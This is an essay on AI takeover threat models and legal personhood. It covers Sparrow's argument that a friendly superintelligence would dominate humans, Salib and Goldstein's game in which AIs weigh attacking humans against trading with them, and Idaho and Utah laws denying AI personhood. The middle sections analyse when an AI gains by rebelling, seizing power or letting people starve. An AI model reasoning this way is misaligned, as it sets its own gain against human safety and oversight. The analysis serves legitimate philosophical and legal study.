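Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1970 that people might one day survive only if computers allowed it. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," he said. Many researchers who worry about this study how to make such machines friendly. Robert Sparrow thinks friendliness would not solve the problem, because even a friendly superintelligence would be humanity's master.

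His argument relies on the republican theory of freedom, which has nothing to do with the American party. On a more familiar view, a woman is free as long as nobody stops her from doing what she wants. Philip Pettit, the theory's leading modern defender, thinks that she must also be free from domination. One party dominates another to the extent that:

1. it has the capacity to interfere with the other;
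2. it can do so arbitrarily, without having to respect the other's interests as the other sees them; and
3. the interference affects choices that the other is in a position to make.

A kind owner may let her dog roam the house, but she can shut it in the kitchen whenever she likes. Pettit's informal test for domination is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects that humans would try to please a superintelligent AI much as dogs try to please their owners.

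Sparrow argues that a friendly AI's power would be arbitrary even if it interfered only in humans' interests, because people must be able to contest a decision and, if they are not convinced, to stop it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligent AI the way citizens can ultimately overthrow a government.

A harder case for Sparrow is an AI that never wants to harm humans and never wants to change its own motives. He admits this case pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits. He still counts it as domination, because the AI could harm people if it wanted to. He would be satisfied only if the AI's design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm people, and he doubts anyone could build such a machine.

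Sparrow is probably right that a friendly AI would dominate humans, but it doesn't follow that they should refuse to live under one. Freedom from domination is one good among many. A mother whose daughter is dying of leukaemia might accept an AI master in exchange for a cure, and it would be hard to tell her she was wrong. Most people already put up with some domination at work. Sparrow himself allows that humans should perhaps agree to become a friendly AI's pets in some circumstances, though he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular.

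However, even a kind master can make mistakes. An owner may think her dog is content when its teeth hurt. People who can contest a decision have some chance of correcting such a mistake, so this power matters even to someone who cares only about welfare. The mother would also be accepting a master for her grandchildren. They could not leave if the AI stopped being kind, whereas an employee who dislikes her manager can usually resign.

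### Salib and Goldstein's game

Sparrow concludes that people should reconsider developing AI at all. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask what the law could do if companies develop it anyway. They focus mainly on moderately powerful AIs, which have some chance of escaping human control but can't be sure of winning a conflict.

The model is a game between two players, humans and AIs, who can each attack the other or leave it alone. Humans attack by shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. AIs attack by permanently preventing humans from pursuing their own goals. Because AIs start out as property, a company may delete one that pursues the wrong goals, and the authorities will help if it resists.

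| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein invented the numbers in this example, and only their relative sizes matter. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Whatever humans do, the AIs do better by attacking, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if both had held back. Economists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

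Humans and AIs could not solve the problem by signing a peace treaty, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then design a vaccine for a company in exchange for computing time for its own use. If the company took the vaccine but withheld the computing time, a court would make the company provide it. Property rights would let the AI keep what it had earned, and the right to sue would stop people from threatening to damage it to get better terms.

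In the model, each honest trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack could bring 5,000. But an attack ends the game, whereas the two sides can trade again and again. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, more than an attack could have brought. These rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it, because if the AIs expect humans to attack, they still do better by attacking too.

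### Why a right against needless harm would do little

Salib and Goldstein also consider a weaker right, which they compare to anti-cruelty law. Humans could not needlessly switch off, delete or reprogram an AI, but they could still make it work for them all the time. In the model, if humans exploit an AI and it obeys, the AI now gets 1,500 instead of 0, and humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI does better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000, and humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000.

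With these numbers, the weaker right prevents conflict, but a small change can make it fail. Suppose attacking a peaceful opponent brings 3,999 instead of 5,000. To stop the AIs from rebelling, humans would have to give them more than 1,000, which would leave humans with less than 2,999. Humans would then prefer to leave the AIs alone and get 3,000. But the AIs could then get 3,999 by attacking, so no level of protection would prevent conflict.

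Even if the payoffs were favorable, AIs would have reason to doubt that the protection would last, since humans would lose as much as AIs gained from it. Salib and Goldstein point to factory farms as evidence that people rarely stay kind when kindness is expensive, and claim that consumers won't bear even small costs to prevent massive suffering. California's vote for Proposition 12 shows that this claim is too strong, but pigs can't offer anyone anything in return for keeping such a law.

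The peace would also depend on humans continuing to exploit the AIs. If humans became kinder and left them alone, the AIs' best move would be to attack. Salib and Goldstein admit this is strange.

### If humans are the weaker party

When the roles are reversed, the weaker right becomes the welfare code. The AIs exploit humans, and humans obey because they get 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by rebelling. But in the model, the AIs have a strategic reason to be generous only because a rebellion would hurt them. If the people in the river town could not hurt the AI, its only reason to keep the code would be kindness.

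Rights to own property, make contracts and sue would protect humans better than welfare laws would, and humans already have them. By Salib and Goldstein's reasoning, a strong AI should respect these rights as long as it expects to gain more from trading with humans than from attacking them. On their numbers, each trade is worth 3 to the AI and an attack is worth 5,000, so the AI must expect at least 1,667 more trades. If each trade had a one in a thousand chance of being the last, the AI could expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total, and would do better by attacking.

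The game must also have no known end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each might attack just before it. Each would expect this and attack a little earlier, and so on until the arrangement collapsed.

A more serious problem is that the model treats the gain from an attack as a single sum, although captured land and power stations go on producing. Salib and Goldstein's own example of an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers shows why this matters. The AI is better than humans at everything, including maintaining its own computers, but it might still hire a woman to maintain them because her work would free chips for finding primes.

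Suppose a human worker helps an AI find three more primes a day. If chips are scarce and electricity is plentiful, the AI gains by keeping her alive, because she doesn't need chips to live. But if electricity is scarce, and the AI could find four primes a day with the power it takes to feed and house her, it loses one prime every day she is alive. More trade would increase the loss. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve, and that the most powerful AIs might need nothing from humans.

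Even profitable trade would not make humans the AIs' legal equals. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) discusses the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman master let his slave manage. The slave could use it to run a business and trade with free people, but he had no legal personality and his master could take the fund back. If AIs controlled the courts and the police, a human shopkeeper might similarly trade successfully for years without legal personality, while the AIs could take the business at any time.

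Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the rights that humans have to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement, because a rapid change in AIs' numbers or abilities could upset the balance of power. A powerful AI that reasoned the same way about humans might read their messages, restrict what they could study and limit births. It would have less reason to worry about births, since humans take years to raise a child, while an AI can copy itself almost instantly.

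They take no firm position on whether AIs should vote, because foreigners and foreign companies can usually trade safely without voting. Humans could likewise have bank accounts and enforceable contracts but no say in the welfare code.

### Who counts as a person under present law

Humans might hope that AIs would recognise them as legal persons because they can reason, speak and keep promises. Present law offers little precedent for this. According to Chesterman, legislators may grant legal personality because it is useful, as they do for companies, or because they think the entity matters morally, as human beings do. Human beings have legal personality simply because they are human. Citing the failed petitions for the chimpanzees Tommy and Kiko, Chesterman concludes that the law's moral community "remains species-bound".

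A river in New Zealand and some temples in India are exceptions because they are legal persons, but none of them had to show any ability to qualify. The river has spiritual significance for the Māori people, and human guardians look after its interests.

In 2022 Idaho became the first American state to pass a statute denying personhood to both animals and AI, along with "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. According to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the first draft, by Representative Tammy Nichols, denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects". Read literally, that included humans, who are animals, and arguably companies, as inanimate objects. Her revised version added the word "nonhuman" and preserved the status of companies.

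Nichols told a committee that the farming industry had raised the issue because it feared personhood for farm animals. She knew of no attempt to win such personhood in Idaho and called the bill "proactive". Her examples from elsewhere included an orangutan, presumably Sandra from the Buenos Aires Zoo, that had supposedly kept its personhood when it moved to Florida. Senator Michelle Stennett asked how the bill could be consistent with personhood for companies. Nichols replied only that it would not affect them. The bill passed the House 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5.

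Utah followed in 2024 with a law that defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens* and forbids courts and other public bodies to recognise legal personhood in AI, non-human animals, plants, land, weather or astronomical objects. The ban also applies to the legislature, although a later legislature could repeal it. Representative Walt Brooks, the bill's sponsor, said that it identified personhood "as a human being, and that's it", but the statute doesn't list companies among the excluded entities. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reports that the bill passed the House 58 to 11 and the Senate 19 to 6, with the Senate vote following party lines. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional.

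Neither statute makes an exception for intelligence or sentience, so an AI that could feel pain and argue its own case would be denied legal personhood just as a rock would. Yet, as *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out, Utah's policy is that "unborn persons" have the same right to life as people who have been born, although an early embryo can neither think nor feel. In Idaho, a company could be a legal person even if an AI made all its decisions, but the AI could not be one.

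Chesterman worries that companies would use AI personhood to avoid blame, which is a respectable reason to deny it for now. If a driverless car were its own legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. But this reason doesn't apply to elephants, and the two statutes would exclude even an AI that had enough money to pay for the harm it caused.

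Chesterman thinks the question may eventually be whether AIs will recognise humans. An AI that copied Idaho's approach could recognise other AIs and the companies they owned, but exclude humans regardless of their abilities.

Humans might not do better if AIs based rights on ability. Chesterman suggests that the law might one day recognise a machine that showed lasting consciousness, empathy and accountability. Most human adults would meet that standard, but babies would not. If the standard were intelligence, a superhuman AI could set it higher than any human could reach. Humans would be safer under a rule that gave rights to every being able to suffer, including pigs.
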